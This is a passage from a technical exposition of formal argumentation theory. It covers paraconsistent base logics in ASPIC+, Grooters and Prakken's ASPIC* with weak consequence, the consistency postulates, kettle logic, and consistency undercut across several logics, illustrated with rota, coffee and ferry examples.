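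The step from "Ann is on duty" and "Ann is off or Ben is on" to "Ben is on" is a disjunctive syllogism, which is invalid in LP. The entries still cannot all hold if a, b and c are each only true or only false, so at least one of the three must be both true and false. Let D be the sentence (a ∧ ¬a) ∨ (b ∧ ¬b) ∨ (c ∧ ¬c), which states that at least one of the claims is contradictory. D follows from the entries in LP, but so does ¬D, because ¬D is a classical logical truth and all of those are also logical truths in LP.

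The arguments for D and ¬D cannot attack each other, since both end in strict rules. The only way to defeat the argument for D is to attack one of the entries, which requires an argument for that entry's negation. Grooters and Prakken show that no such argument can be built in LP. In each row below, all four entries hold, but the negations in the last column are plainly false and so do not follow.

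| a | b | c | Values of the four entries | Negations that do not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | B | T, T, B, B | ¬a and ¬(¬a ∨ b) |
| T | B | T | T, B, T, B | ¬(¬a ∨ c) |
| B | F | F | B, B, B, T | ¬(¬b ∨ ¬c) |

No argument attacks any other, so under all of Dung's semantics there is one extension, and it contains everything. The system accepts both D and ¬D, which violates direct consistency. (The last lines of the published example print "or" for "and" inside the brackets, which turns D into (a ∨ ¬a) ∨ (b ∨ ¬b) ∨ (c ∨ ¬c). The negation of that sentence does not follow from the entries, because it is plainly false in the first row.)

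The purpose of adding argumentation to LP was to let attacks decide which conclusions to withdraw, but here the system accepts both D and ¬D and withdraws nothing. This is a problem even though an advocate of LP might accept both, and some argumentation frameworks do tolerate weak conflicts among accepted conclusions.

The same four entries also lead to contradictory conclusions in the relevance logics R and RM, which Grooters and Prakken did not test. If consequence is taken to be derivability, both logics derive D from the entries by distributing "and" over "or", and both have ¬D as a theorem. Neither derives the negation of an entry, because whatever they derive is also valid in a three-valued logic with LP's tables for "and", "or" and "not", and the assignments above therefore rule out these negations here too.

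### A shorter counterexample in da Costa's system

The other logic that failed is Cω (C-omega), which da Costa published in 1974. In the semantics that Grooters and Prakken use, every sentence is either true or false, and the connectives "and", "or" and "if" (written ⊃) work classically. Negation works as it does in mbCiw. The negation of a false sentence is true, but the negation of a true one may be true or false, so explosion fails.

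Three premises are enough to show that the accepted conclusions can be inconsistent in Cω. Suppose a timetable records that the ferry is running (a), that the café on the island is open if the ferry is running (a ⊃ b), and that the café is not open if the ferry is running (a ⊃ ¬b). Modus ponens is valid in Cω, so the premises yield both b and ¬b. An attack on either argument would require deriving the negation of one of the premises. But a, b and ¬b can all be true while the negations of the three premises are false, since in Cω the negation of a true sentence can be false. None of these negations therefore follows from the premises, so neither argument is attacked, and the system accepts both that the café is open and that it is not.

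A classical reasoner would use reductio ad absurdum here. This rule says that if assuming the ferry is running leads to a contradiction, then the ferry is not running, but Cω lacks the rule.

Allowing attacks on the conclusions of strict rules, which ASPIC+ forbids, would replace the inconsistency with a different problem. The arguments for b and ¬b would attack each other, so no extension would contain both. But nothing would attack the three premises, so the system would still accept them. Since they strictly imply both b and ¬b, strict closure would fail. Prakken's course reader *Computational Argumentation* (2025) gives this as a reason for keeping the restriction. Another option is to design new attack rules specially for LP.

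### Tracing a contradiction back to its premises

LP and Cω can both derive a contradiction from the premises, but neither can turn it into an argument against one of them. Dung and Thang (2014), in *Closure and Consistency In Logic-Associated Argumentation*, identify a condition that prevents this. Call a set of claims inconsistent if the strict rules lead from it to some claim and its negation, and minimal inconsistent if this is not true of any smaller part of it. Their condition, the self-contradiction axiom, is as follows:

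For every minimal inconsistent set X and every member σ of X, the strict rules lead from X to ¬σ.

Dung and Thang prove that this keeps accepted conclusions consistent in systems without preferences. Grooters and Prakken extend the proof to preferences, which requires the axioms of the knowledge base to be consistent and the ordering of arguments to be reasonable. The main idea of the proof is this:

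1. Suppose the conclusions of an extension are inconsistent. Trace them back to the axioms, uncertain premises and defeasible conclusions they rest on, and choose a minimal inconsistent set of these.
2. The set cannot consist only of axioms, because the axioms are consistent. Let B be the weakest argument for a member of the set.
3. By the self-contradiction axiom, the members of the set yield an argument A against the conclusion of B.
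4. A rests on nothing weaker than B, so its attack on B succeeds.
5. Anything that defeats A defeats one of the arguments it rests on. The extension defends those arguments, so it also defends A and must contain it.
6. The extension now contains both A and B, although A defeats B. This is impossible, because extensions are conflict-free.

The axiom requires the negation of every member because only an attack on the weakest one is sure to succeed. In the simpler rota with the entries p, q and ¬(p ∧ q), LP allows an attack only on the third. If that entry is more reliable than the other two, the attack fails, and the system accepts both p ∧ q and ¬(p ∧ q). With preferences, LP therefore violates consistency even in this small example.

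Dung and Thang proved that contraposition guarantees the self-contradiction axiom but also brings explosion. The axiom is weaker than contraposition. A system with no strict rules satisfies it, because its only minimal inconsistent sets consist of a claim and its negation, and each member is the negation of the other. A list of rules about a particular subject also satisfies it if the list includes their contrapositives. For example, the rules a → b and ¬b → ¬a satisfy the axiom, but an unrelated claim cannot be derived from a and ¬a with them. A weak logic is therefore not necessarily unsafe. The accepted conclusions may become inconsistent when the logic can derive contradictions from several premises but cannot refute those premises.

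Dung and Thang also think that adding every contrapositive is sometimes unnatural. Suppose a strict rule states that the presumption "birds fly" does not apply to penguins. Its contrapositive lets a reasoner who merely assumes that the presumption applies to a bird conclude that the bird is not a penguin. Dung and Thang call this "a rather slippery way to make a conclusion". Prakken defends contrapositives by appealing to the meaning of deduction, as he and Modgil do to justify protecting strict conclusions from attack. The self-contradiction axiom avoids this dispute because it requires a refutation only when the claims already conflict, and the assumption about birds conflicts with nothing until someone claims that the bird is a penguin.

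### Weak consequence

Grooters and Prakken's repair uses Rescher and Manor's weak consequence, the most permissive way of reasoning from maximal consistent subsets. A claim is a weak consequence of a set if at least one of the set's maximal consistent subsets classically implies it. Requiring the subset to be maximal makes no difference, because every consistent subset is part of a maximal one.

The claim that it will not rain (¬s) is not a weak consequence of John's statement q and Mary's statement ¬q, because no consistent subset of these statements implies ¬s. But when the premises are consistent, weak consequence agrees with classical logic, so disjunctive syllogism still holds.

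Weak consequence also satisfies the self-contradiction axiom. Removing one member from a minimal inconsistent set leaves a consistent set that classically implies the negation of that member. In Priest's example, a, ¬a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ c therefore yield an argument against ¬b ∨ ¬c. In the ferry example, the two conditionals yield ¬a.

| Source of strict rules | Explosive? | Satisfies the self-contradiction axiom? |
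|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Yes | Yes |
| No strict rules | No | Yes |
| Rules on one subject, with contrapositives | No | Yes |
| LP | No | No |
| Cω | No | No |
| Weak consequence, one step at a time | No | Yes |

The qualification in the last row matters because weak consequence does not satisfy Cut, as the stock about sunshine and a temperature of 18 degrees showed. Grooters and Prakken point out that this allows the detour through "or" again. Both steps have consistent premises, so each is a valid weak consequence, and together they lead from John's and Mary's statements to ¬s. An ordinary ASPIC+ system with these strict rules would therefore be as vulnerable as one with classical rules.

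Some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Take a logic that is no stronger than classical logic, recognises {q ∨ ¬s, ¬q, s} as inconsistent, and allows both addition and the chaining of inferences. If it also satisfies the self-contradiction axiom, we can reason as follows:

1. ¬s follows from q ∨ ¬s, ¬q and s, by the axiom.
2. q ∨ ¬s follows from q, by addition.
3. ¬s follows from q, ¬q and s, by chaining.

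This has the same harmful effect as explosion, though it is not quite explosion because s is one of the premises. The statements of John, Mary and the forecaster would together yield an argument against the forecast, so grounded semantics would again fail to accept it. LP avoids this problem by violating the axiom, whereas weak consequence satisfies the axiom and can avoid the problem only by not allowing chaining.

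### Arguments without consecutive strict steps

Grooters and Prakken therefore changed the definition of an argument. In their framework, ASPIC*, a strict rule can take as input only items from the knowledge base and conclusions of defeasible rules, not the conclusion of another strict rule. A defeasible rule can still use any conclusion, so an argument may contain several strict steps as long as a defeasible step separates them.

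Weakening the logic loses little when the claims involved are consistent. If a series of classical inferences leads from such claims to a conclusion, the conclusion also follows from them in a single step, and ASPIC* has a strict rule for that step.

In the coffee example, there is no direct argument from q and ¬q to ¬s because ¬s is not a weak consequence of them, and there is no detour because it would need two strict steps in a row. Nothing attacks the forecast, so it is accepted even under grounded semantics. This holds even if John and Mary both say that they are unreliable, since the forecast no longer depends on a defence by either of them.

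ASPIC* also handles the example of John the poor witness, in which ASPIC Lite accepted a contradiction because it had deleted the only argument that could defeat John's claim. ASPIC* keeps that argument because the two claims its strict rule applies to are consistent with each other. It therefore accepts Mary's statement but neither of the claims about sugar and sweetness. Grooters and Prakken argue that keeping such arguments does little harm, because they come from a designer's choice of defeasible rules, whereas explosion would produce an argument against every claim.

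Forbidding consecutive strict steps also has a computational benefit. In ordinary ASPIC+ with classical rules, a program can go from p to ¬¬p, then to ¬¬¬¬p, and eventually back to p, so there are infinitely many arguments for p. Grooters and Prakken also exclude strict steps that have superfluous conditions or merely repeat one of their conditions. With a finite knowledge base and finitely many defeasible rules, each conclusion then has only finitely many arguments. Each argument therefore has only finitely many attackers, and a program can build the grounded extension by Dung's step-by-step method.

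### The restated postulates

Caminada and Amgoud's strict closure condition allows any number of strict steps, so Grooters and Prakken had to revise it. In their version, an extension is closed if its conclusions are exactly those that follow from applying at most one strict rule to its axioms, uncertain premises and defeasible conclusions. It is consistent if these results do not include both a claim and its negation. They also add a postulate of logical closure, which requires an extension to accept every weak consequence of the conclusions it accepts.

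The consistency proof adapts Dung and Thang's proofs instead of relying on Modgil and Prakken's earlier theorem, because weak consequence does not satisfy contraposition. For example, a ∧ b is a weak consequence of {a, b, c, ¬a}, in which c plays no part. If we replace c with ¬(a ∧ b), contraposition would require ¬c to follow, but no consistent subset of the new set implies ¬c.

| Result for ASPIC* with weak consequence | What it assumes |
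|---|---|
| An extension contains all subarguments of its arguments | Nothing further |
| Revised strict closure | Nothing further |
| Revised consistency | Consistent axioms and a reasonable ordering |
| Logical closure | Consistent axioms and a reasonable ordering |
| Excluding superfluous conditions in strict steps leaves the conclusions unchanged | Adding such conditions never makes an argument stronger, and removing them never makes it weaker |

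The results hold for grounded, complete, preferred and stable extensions. A reasonable ordering ranks arguments built only from axioms and strict rules above all others, and extending an argument by a strict step does not change its rank. In any finite group of arguments, at least one member must also be no stronger than an argument built from the rest by strict steps. Ranking arguments by their weakest link or by their last defeasible rules meets these conditions.

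Caminada and Amgoud's original conditions of strict closure and indirect consistency also hold under the same assumptions as the revised postulate. One of Grooters and Prakken's lemmas implies that, under these assumptions, the conclusions of every extension are classically consistent. Weak and classical consequence coincide for a consistent set, so logical closure means that the extension already accepts every classical consequence of its conclusions, and applying more strict rules cannot add anything. The revision makes a difference only for sets such as {p, ¬p}, from which repeated strict steps reach every claim, and no extension has such a set of conclusions.

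### Unrelated conclusions

The theorems about spreading contradictions are weaker. In 2014, Grooters and Prakken assumed that any paraconsistent logic would secure non-interference and crash-resistance, and left the proofs for later. They did not supply the proofs in their 2016 paper, and one of its examples shows that the assumption was wrong for stable semantics. In that example, a single rule that undercuts itself leaves the system without a stable extension, as John's remark about himself did. Grooters and Prakken say that satisfying the two postulates takes more than paraconsistency.

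They prove instead that ASPIC* is not trivialising. This requires only one knowledge base that contains a claim and its negation, and one formula for which that knowledge base yields no strict argument. Their proof uses the knowledge base {φ, ¬φ} and the formula φ ∧ ¬φ. The result would be compatible with a system in which John and Mary's disagreement refuted every weather forecast, as long as the system did not yield the explicit contradiction.

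A better reason to trust ASPIC* is that weak consequence satisfies Pre-Relevance, the condition from which Borg and Straßer derive non-interference. ASPIC* therefore probably satisfies non-interference under grounded, complete and preferred semantics, at least without preferences, but Grooters and Prakken left the question to future work.

Defeasible rules could also make the detour possible again. Suppose a designer adds the rule q ∨ ¬s ⇒ ¬(¬q ∧ s), whose conclusion just restates its condition. John's statement strictly yields q ∨ ¬s, and the new rule turns this into a defeasible conclusion. A second strict step then combines that conclusion with Mary's ¬q to give ¬s. This does not violate non-interference, because the rule connects the coffee with the weather. But a designer who uses ASPIC* has to make sure that defeasible rules do not just repeat deductive steps.

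### A paraconsistent logic or a restriction on classical logic?

Weak consequence is paraconsistent by the usual definition, and Grooters and Prakken present their work as an attempt to replace classical logic with a weaker source of strict rules. They acknowledge that they also had to change the argument system. In his 2025 course reader, Prakken calls weak consequence an "inconsistency-tolerant variant of classical logic". He describes ASPIC* as adding two constraints on how arguments are built: strict rules apply only to classically consistent sets, and they cannot be chained.

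The second description fits the proofs better. Weak consequence has no truth value for contradictory claims and does not reinterpret "not" or "or". It satisfies the self-contradiction axiom because, in classical logic, the negation of any member of a minimal inconsistent set can be derived from the other members. LP and Cω lack this ability. Because weak consequence lacks Cut, it is not a base logic in the usual sense.

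Grooters and Prakken also compare ASPIC* with classical argumentation in which every argument has consistent premises, none of them superfluous. They prove that the two systems accept the same conclusions under all four semantics if there are no axioms or defeasible rules and an argument's strength depends only on its premises. In this special case, replacing classical logic with weak consequence leads to the same accepted conclusions as keeping classical logic and banning inconsistent premises.

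The success of ASPIC* therefore supports keeping classical logic and restricting its use more than it supports adopting LP or Cω. It does not show that every other paraconsistent logic must fail, and Grooters and Prakken planned to test more of them. For instance, a logic of formal inconsistency can supply the attack that was missing in the ferry example if someone marks b as consistent, written ∘b. Supposing a then yields b and ¬b, which together with ∘b entail everything, including ¬a. So ¬a follows from the two conditionals and ∘b, which gives an argument against a. But a, the conditionals and ∘b together also entail every unrelated claim, so the system again has an explosive argument against the forecast.

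## Whether an accepted position may contain a contradiction

LP failed the test of direct consistency because the system built on it accepted both a sentence and its negation. An advocate of LP can reply that a logic designed to tolerate contradictions will sometimes yield them, and that this is a fault only if accepted conclusions ought to be consistent. Caminada and Amgoud proposed consistency as a postulate, so whether to require it depends on the reasons for it.

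When people ask whether a system may contain a contradiction, they may have any of three questions in mind:

- May the premises conflict?
- May supported claims conflict, where a claim is supported if the system can build an argument for it?
- May accepted claims conflict?

Almost everyone in the field agrees that the premises in a database may conflict, since argument systems are designed to handle such conflicts. Theorists disagree only about whether the premises of a single argument may conflict. Arieli and Strasser, in *On Minimality and Consistency Tolerance in Logical Argumentation Frameworks*, hold that the definition of an argument need not require consistent premises, and sometimes should not. Supported claims also conflict in every system that can represent John and Mary's dispute about the coffee. The consistency postulate does not rule out conflict among premises or among supported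 claims, because it applies only to what the system accepts together.

### A position to hold or act on

One reason for the postulate is that a person should be able to believe everything in an accepted set together. Baroni, Cerutti and Giacomin say in *A Generalized Notion of Consistency with Applications to Formal Argumentation* that two contradictory statements cannot both have labels expressing belief, because nobody can believe both. Dialetheists dispute this for a few special sentences, but hardly for everyday ones such as "there is sugar in this cup of coffee".

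Another reason is that people act on accepted conclusions. Suppose a manager consults the rota to decide whether to find a replacement for Ann. If the system accepts both that Ann is on duty and that she is not, the manager is left with the same reasons for and against finding a replacement that the conflicting entries gave before the program ran.

Classical logic gives another reason to require consistency. An inconsistent set closed under classical rules contains every claim, so a system with such rules needs consistency to avoid triviality. This reason does not apply if the base logic is LP, but the reasons about belief and action still do, because neither depends on explosion.

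Consistency can also be more or less strict. Baroni and colleagues define it with one relation that specifies which items conflict, such as an argument and its target, and another that specifies which labels are too favourable for two conflicting items to have at once. By changing only the second relation, they obtain a series of standards that correspond to familiar semantics.

| Standard | Pairs of labels it forbids for an attacker and its target |
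|---|---|
| Conflict-free | Both accepted |
| Admissible | The above, and an undecided attacker with an accepted target |
| Complete | The above, and an accepted attacker with an undecided target |
| Stable | The above, and both undecided |

Complete and stable semantics also require a reasoner to accept any argument whose attackers are all rejected.

A fair summary of a disagreement may need a looser standard than a position that someone holds, as the coffee example shows. Each of its two stable extensions accepts one witness's statement and meets the strictest standard. If we summarise the extensions by giving every argument a single status, both statements are credulously justified, since each belongs to one extension but not the other. Baroni and colleagues class this status as intermediate, like "undecided". The strictest standard doesn't allow two arguments that attack each other to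 both have intermediate labels, so the summary fails it, even though both extensions meet it. The summary does meet the weakest standard, which forbids only full acceptance of both sides.

### Kettle logic

The postulate might also seem to protect a reasoner against people who argue inconsistently. Freud tells of a man accused of returning a borrowed kettle with holes in it. The man replied that he had returned it undamaged, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he had never borrowed it. Kampik's *Kettle Logic in Abstract Argumentation* examines when an arguer benefits from advancing mutually inconsistent arguments against one claim.

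Let t be the target argument, and let S be a set of new arguments that is not conflict-free. A semantics is vulnerable to what Kampik calls rejection kettle logic if some framework meets three conditions:

1. Without S, t belongs to every extension.
2. With S, t belongs to no extension.
3. No conflict-free part of S is enough to keep t out of every extension.

In a second form, S takes t from being in every extension to being in only some or none. In a third, S takes t from being in at least one extension to being in none. Every form requires that no conflict-free part of S achieve the same result. Freud's borrower does not meet this requirement, because any one of his excuses would have defeated the complaint by itself.

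Kampik's main example is an abstract graph, which a trial can illustrate. A security camera places the defendant in a shop (t). Adam testifies that Bea is a liar (a). The defence can call two witnesses. Bea would say that the camera's clock was wrong and that Carl is a liar (b), and Carl would say that Adam is a liar (c). So b attacks t and c, a attacks b, and c attacks a.

| Witnesses the defence calls | Arguments accepted |
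|---|---|
| Neither | Camera, Adam |
| Bea | Camera, Adam |
| Carl | Camera, Carl |
| Both | None |

With both witnesses in court, Adam, Bea and Carl discredit one another in a circle. An extension that contains t must also contain a, to defend t against b. It must then contain b, to defend a against c, but b attacks t. Grounded, complete and preferred semantics therefore yield only the empty set, and there is no stable extension. The defence can neutralise the camera evidence only by calling two witnesses, one of whom says the other is a liar.

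Kampik proves that all of Dung's semantics and six more recent ones are vulnerable to all three forms. The only exception in the survey is naive semantics, whose extensions are the maximal conflict-free sets. It avoids the problem by not requiring extensions to defend their members. But this makes it a poor guide to what to accept, because every argument that does not attack itself then belongs to some extension, even if an unattacked argument attacks it.

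Finite graphs without cycles avoid kettle logic under every semantics that Kampik considers. But a ban on cycles would exclude ordinary disagreements like John and Mary's, whose arguments form a cycle because they attack each other. Kampik also considers a rule of debate that forbids any move that would complete a case of kettle logic. The rule works in general, but Kampik concedes that it is inelegant because it applies only after the semantics has produced the unwanted result.

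All the extensions in these examples are conflict-free. The inconsistency is in what the defence advances, not in what the court accepts, so requiring accepted sets to be consistent does not prevent it. Kettle logic also does not require any one speaker to contradict himself. Kampik points out that two apparent opponents can produce it together, for example if one calls Bea and the other calls Carl.

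Kampik leaves open whether the results show that kettle logic is sometimes legitimate or that the usual semantics are less rational than their designers suppose. In the trial, the court withholds judgement, which seems reasonable because it has a reason to distrust each witness and cannot tell who is lying. A lawyer who vouched for both Bea and Carl would be at fault, but that is a standard for speakers, not for a court weighing testimony. Kettle logic therefore gives the consistency postulate less support than it first appears to.

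### Reporting both sides

The case against the postulate starts from another use of argument systems, reporting conflicting evidence. A doctor who asks what two conflicting blood tests show should be told both results, but a program that must return a consistent set cannot report both.

Defenders of the postulate can answer that "one test found an infection and the other did not" is consistent. The doctor needs a list of supported claims, which may conflict, and a system can provide one without accepting both sides of a conflict. Preferred semantics does this by putting each side in its own extension.

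Reporting separate extensions can be unwieldy, though. A file with twenty unrelated disputes between equally reliable sources has 2²⁰ preferred extensions, or more than a million, each containing one side of every dispute. One inconsistent set that records both sides of all twenty disputes would be much easier to read, and it would also show which claims nobody disputes.

LP's output for Priest's four-entry rota is also less absurd when read as a report. It includes the sentence that at least one of the claims about Ann, Ben and Carla is contradictory, which is a useful warning to whoever maintains the rota. It also includes the negation of that sentence, but the negation is a logical truth of LP and so adds no information about the rota. However, the output doesn't much help a manager who has to decide whom to call.

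So LP's failure counts heavily against using it to choose a position, but much less against using it to describe a body of evidence. A list of accepted sentences does not show whether it is a position or a description of the evidence. A person who reads "Ann is on duty" in the output may take it as a conclusion when the output only records that somebody said so.

### Marking conclusions as plausible

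ASPIC?, a variant of ASPIC+ whose name includes the question mark, makes this distinction in the language itself. Every defeasible rule has a conclusion of the form φ?, which we can read as "plausibly φ". The formula ¬φ? means "plausibly not φ", not "it is not plausible that φ". The system then treats two kinds of conflict differently:

- A strong conflict holds between φ and ¬φ, between φ? and ¬φ, or between φ and ¬φ?. At least one side is unmarked, and no extension may contain both.
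- A weak conflict holds between φ? and ¬φ?. An extension may contain both.

Weak conflicts still matter because an extension has to defend its members against weak attacks. Any counterattack, weak or strong, is enough against a weak attack, but a strong attack requires a strong counterattack.

In the coffee example, John's statement yields q? (plausibly there is sugar), Mary's yields ¬q?, and the forecaster's yields s? (plausibly it will rain). If all three are equally strong, the results are as follows:

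| Semantics | Plausible conclusions accepted |
|---|---|
| Grounded | s? |
| Preferred | One extension: q?, ¬q? and s? |
| Stable | Three extensions: s? with q?, s? with ¬q?, and s? with both |

The two statements can appear in the same preferred extension because each counters the other's weak attack. If a laboratory test then establishes as an axiom that the coffee contains no sugar (¬q), the system rejects John's claim, q?, because the axiom conflicts strongly with it and nothing can attack an axiom. The system keeps Mary's claim, which agrees with the test.

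The forecast is still accepted, even under grounded semantics, because the classical rule of explosion applies to q and ¬q, and the system has derived only q? and ¬q?. The marks therefore prevent explosion when both conflicting conclusions come from defeasible rules. But if someone enters q and ¬q as ordinary, unmarked premises, explosion yields an argument against the forecast as before.

A modified version of ASPIC? handles such cases by deleting inconsistent arguments, as ASPIC Lite does, but keeps those that involve only weak conflicts.

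The known results about closure and consistency in ASPIC+ have been proved to carry over to the original version of ASPIC?, whose extensions contain no strong conflicts. The version with deletions has been proved to satisfy non-interference and crash-resistance under complete semantics. Because these results concern two different systems, they do not show that either one meets all the postulates. This gap matters because deleting arguments caused closure to fail in ASPIC Lite once it had preferences.

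The proof of non-interference also assumes that every atom in the premises of a strict rule appears in its conclusion, unless the premises are inconsistent. Taken literally, this rules out the step from "Ann and Ben are on duty" to "Ann is on duty", as well as disjunctive syllogism. The proof seems to need only the weaker condition that premises on an unrelated subject can be dropped unless they are inconsistent, which is close to Borg and Straßer's Pre-Relevance.

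Marks also make it harder to draw conclusions. The strict rule that a married man has a wife does not apply to "plausibly John is married", so the designer has to add another rule for the plausible claim. Adding too many such rules brings back the original problem. If the system may combine q? and ¬q? into (q ∧ ¬q)? and treat every classical consequence of a plausible claim as plausible, it can derive ¬s?, which weakly attacks the forecast. Since this argument ends in a strict rule, the forecast cannot attack it in return and is no longer in the grounded extension.

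Strictly speaking, an extension with both q? and ¬q? does not violate the consistency postulate, because "plausibly there is sugar" and "plausibly there is no sugar" can both be true. ASPIC? keeps the postulate for firm claims and lets people report conflicting evidence by making weaker claims. Someone deciding whether to serve the coffee to a diabetic guest learns that the evidence about sugar is unresolved, which is more useful than being told both that there is sugar and that there isn't.

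### Accepting arguments that attack each other

In 2012, Ofer Arieli made a more radical proposal to drop the requirement that extensions be conflict-free. Extensions must still defend all their members. Arieli (2013) motivates this with the nature of light in *Towards Constraints Handling by Conflict Tolerance in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. Interference supports the argument that light is a wave, and the photoelectric effect supports the argument that it is a particle. Arieli holds that choosing between them would be arbitrary and that dismissing either would lead to false conclusions about light.

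The example supports tolerating conflicting evidence better than it supports accepting contradictory claims. Interference and the photoelectric effect are both real, and we can accept both without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if we add the premise that nothing can behave like a wave in one experiment and like a particle in another, and a physicist can reject that premise.

Arieli calls a set of arguments p-admissible (for "paraconsistently admissible") if it defends all its members, and p-complete if it contains exactly the arguments it defends. Each argument then gets one of four labels, depending on its relation to the set E:

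| | No member of E attacks it | Some member of E attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to E | Accepted | Both |
| It does not belong to E | Neither | Rejected |

The labels match Belnap's four values, except that they apply to arguments instead of sentences. "Both" means there is evidence for and against the argument.

#### What tolerance gives up

In one of Arieli's examples, arguments A and B attack each other, B attacks C, and C attacks D. The ordinary complete extensions are ∅, {A, C} and {B, D}. The only additional p-complete set is {A, B, C, D}, in which every argument has the label "both". A reasoner who accepts both A and B must also accept C and D, because A defends C by attacking B, and B defends D by attacking C.

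For example, suppose John argues that the coffee contains sugar and Mary argues that it does not. John's statement supports a warning that a diabetic guest should not drink the coffee, but there is also a presumption that the guest may drink it. A reasoner who accepts both statements about sugar must then accept both the warning and the presumption, so the conflict now extends to whether the guest should drink the coffee.

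Arieli also proves that every framework has a non-empty p-complete extension. If some argument has no attacker, even the grounded extension contains it. If every argument has an attacker, so does every attacker, and the set of all arguments therefore defends all its members. The definition is so permissive that accepting every argument in such a framework counts as p-complete. This would include Pollock's example in which Jones, Smith and Robertson call one another unreliable in a circle.

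If an argument has an attacker that nothing attacks in turn, no p-complete set can defend it, so the system rejects it whatever else it accepts. Two contradictory arguments can thus coexist without making every argument acceptable. But conflict-freeness prevented a set from accepting both sides of an unresolved dispute, and defence alone does not.

#### Keeping contradictions to a minimum

Arieli and Reinstra, in *Preferential Reasoning Based On Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, agree that contradictory beliefs are usually undesirable and should be avoided where possible. They therefore discard a labelling if another one gives the label "both" to a proper subset of the arguments that have it in the first.

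Without further constraints, this preference removes all tolerance of contradiction. Every framework has at least one labelling that never uses "both", such as the one for its grounded extension, so a labelling that uses it is never among the best. Only Dung's ordinary admissible sets remain.

The label becomes relevant when a designer requires certain arguments to be accepted. Arieli lets the designer specify a set of arguments that every extension must contain, provided that the set defends its own members. If the designer requires both A and B in the example of the diabetic guest, no ordinary extension qualifies, but {A, B, C, D} does. Arieli proves that a p-complete extension always exists under such constraints. A program can find one with a standard solver for classical logic, because two true-or-false variables can encode the four labels.

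This suggests that conflict-tolerant semantics is useful only when there are independent grounds to keep two arguments that attack each other, as Arieli thinks there are in the case of light. Evenly balanced evidence is not by itself a reason to accept both sides of a dispute.

### Inferring a claim without accepting it

A more recent proposal distinguishes between the claims a reasoner accepts and what follows from them. In *Semantics for Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation, Revisited*, Heyninck and Arieli start with three assumptions, p, q and r, and two strict rules, from p to r and from q to ¬r. Accepting p and q seems reasonable because nothing attacks them. Ordinary semantics, however, requires an extension to contain every assumption it implies. The set {p, q} implies r but does not contain it, and adding r would create a conflict, so the framework has no complete extension.

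Heyninck and Arieli record three things about each assumption: whether the reasoner can infer it, whether the reasoner can defend it, and whether it is free of attack from anything inferred or defended. All three hold for p and q, which the system accepts. The reasoner can infer r but cannot defend it, and q attacks it, so r gets the label "contradictory". Every framework now has exactly one grounded labelling. If the rules are Horn rules, in which atoms lead to a single atom or to falsity, a program can compute the labelling in polynomial time.

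The accepted assumptions p and q do not contradict each other, but their strict consequences include both r and ¬r. Indirect consistency therefore fails if we apply it to everything the reasoner can infer. Heyninck and Arieli hold that supported claims may conflict, and their label shows which claim is in dispute.

Caminada and Amgoud's example about John's marriage has the same structure. Let p be "John is married", q "John is a bachelor" and r "John has a wife". The new semantics accepts both p and q, and labels r contradictory. Caminada and Amgoud treated accepting p and q together as the defect to repair. Whoever maintains the file can see from the label that something is wrong, but the label is on r, while the error must be in p or q. If the designer adds the contrapositives of the rules, p and q attack each other, and the grounded labelling leaves all three claims undecided.

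## Whether the choice of logic changes what is concluded

Argument systems that use different logics can accept the same conclusions, but choosing between LP and classical logic sometimes changes what is accepted, so the choice is more than a matter of convenience. Take the rota with the entries p, q and ¬(p ∧ q), with direct defeat as the only attack rule. Classical logic gives three preferred extensions, each of which leaves out one entry, while LP gives only one, which leaves out ¬(p ∧ q).

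This difference need not come from the logic alone, since direct defeat may suit classical logic better than it suits LP. A fairer comparison gives each logic attack rules that fit it. Arieli and Straßer examined which rules fit which logics in 2020, and in *Compactness and Preservation in Logical Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) they asked when a system can change its logic and keep its conclusions. Ofer Arieli's list of *On-line available papers (by year)* also includes their accepted 2026 journal article, *Representation considerations for logical argumentation frameworks*, whose subtitle names the topics of both conference papers.

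### Attacking inconsistent arguments instead of banning them

A designer who uses classical logic can either ban arguments with inconsistent premises or allow them and rely on the consistency undercut rule to attack them. In the coffee example, where p is John's statement, ¬p is Mary's and r is the forecast, this rule lets the theorem ¬(p ∧ ¬p) attack the explosive argument from p and ¬p to ¬r.

Arieli and Strasser prove that the two methods give the same complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions, as long as no rule allows an attack on an argument without premises. The reasoning is short:

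1. Nothing attacks a theorem, so every complete extension contains all of them.
2. An extension therefore cannot contain an argument that a theorem attacks.
3. If an inconsistent argument attacks something else, a theorem already provides the defence. Deleting the inconsistent argument changes nothing.

The published theorem is wrong about admissible sets. A counterexample uses the premises p, ¬p and r, and the set that contains only the argument from r to r. This set is admissible if the designer bans inconsistent premises, but not if the designer uses consistency undercut, because the explosive argument then attacks the set, which lacks the theorem needed to defend against it. The mistake does not affect the four kinds of extension, because they all contain the theorems.

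The condition about attacks on theorems is essential. Suppose the premises are p ∧ ¬p and r, and a designer lets arguments rebut theorems. The argument from p ∧ ¬p to itself then attacks the theorem ¬(p ∧ ¬p), so the theorem can no longer defend r, and the grounded extension is empty. With a ban on inconsistent premises, the grounded extension would contain r.

### Logics that the rule does not fit

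The proof also assumes that the rule attacks exactly those arguments whose premises are inconsistent in the logic. This is true for classical logic but not for every other logic.

Kleene's three-valued logic has a middle value for claims that are neither true nor false, and only true claims hold. If every atom has the middle value, so does every formula built from "not", "and" and "or". The logic therefore has no theorems, so no argument can attack by consistency undercut. Explosion is still valid, because p and ¬p are never both true. The explosive argument against the forecast remains, and under grounded semantics the system does not accept r.

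LP has the opposite problem, because no set of ordinary premises is inconsistent in it. Arieli and Strasser call the use of consistency undercut in LP "questionable" for this reason. The rule still has targets there, because LP has all the theorems of classical logic, including ¬(p ∧ ¬p). Applied as written, it attacks every argument that uses both John's statement and Mary's, which imposes a classical standard of consistency that is not LP's own.

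In a logic of formal inconsistency, whether contradictory premises are attacked depends on whether the formula they disagree about is marked as consistent. The set {p, ¬p} is not attacked, because ¬(p ∧ ¬p) is not a theorem. If ∘p is added, marking p as consistent, the theorem ¬(p ∧ ¬p ∧ ∘p) attacks any argument that uses all three premises.

| Base logic | Premises | Does consistency undercut remove the argument? | Does a ban on inconsistent premises remove it? |
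|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | p, ¬p | Yes | Yes |
| Kleene | p, ¬p | No | Yes |
| LP | p, ¬p | Yes | No |
| Belnap–Dunn | p, ¬p | No | No |
| Logic of formal inconsistency | p, ¬p | No | No |
| Logic of formal inconsistency | p, ¬p, ∘p | Yes | Yes |

### Attacks that depend on consistency marks

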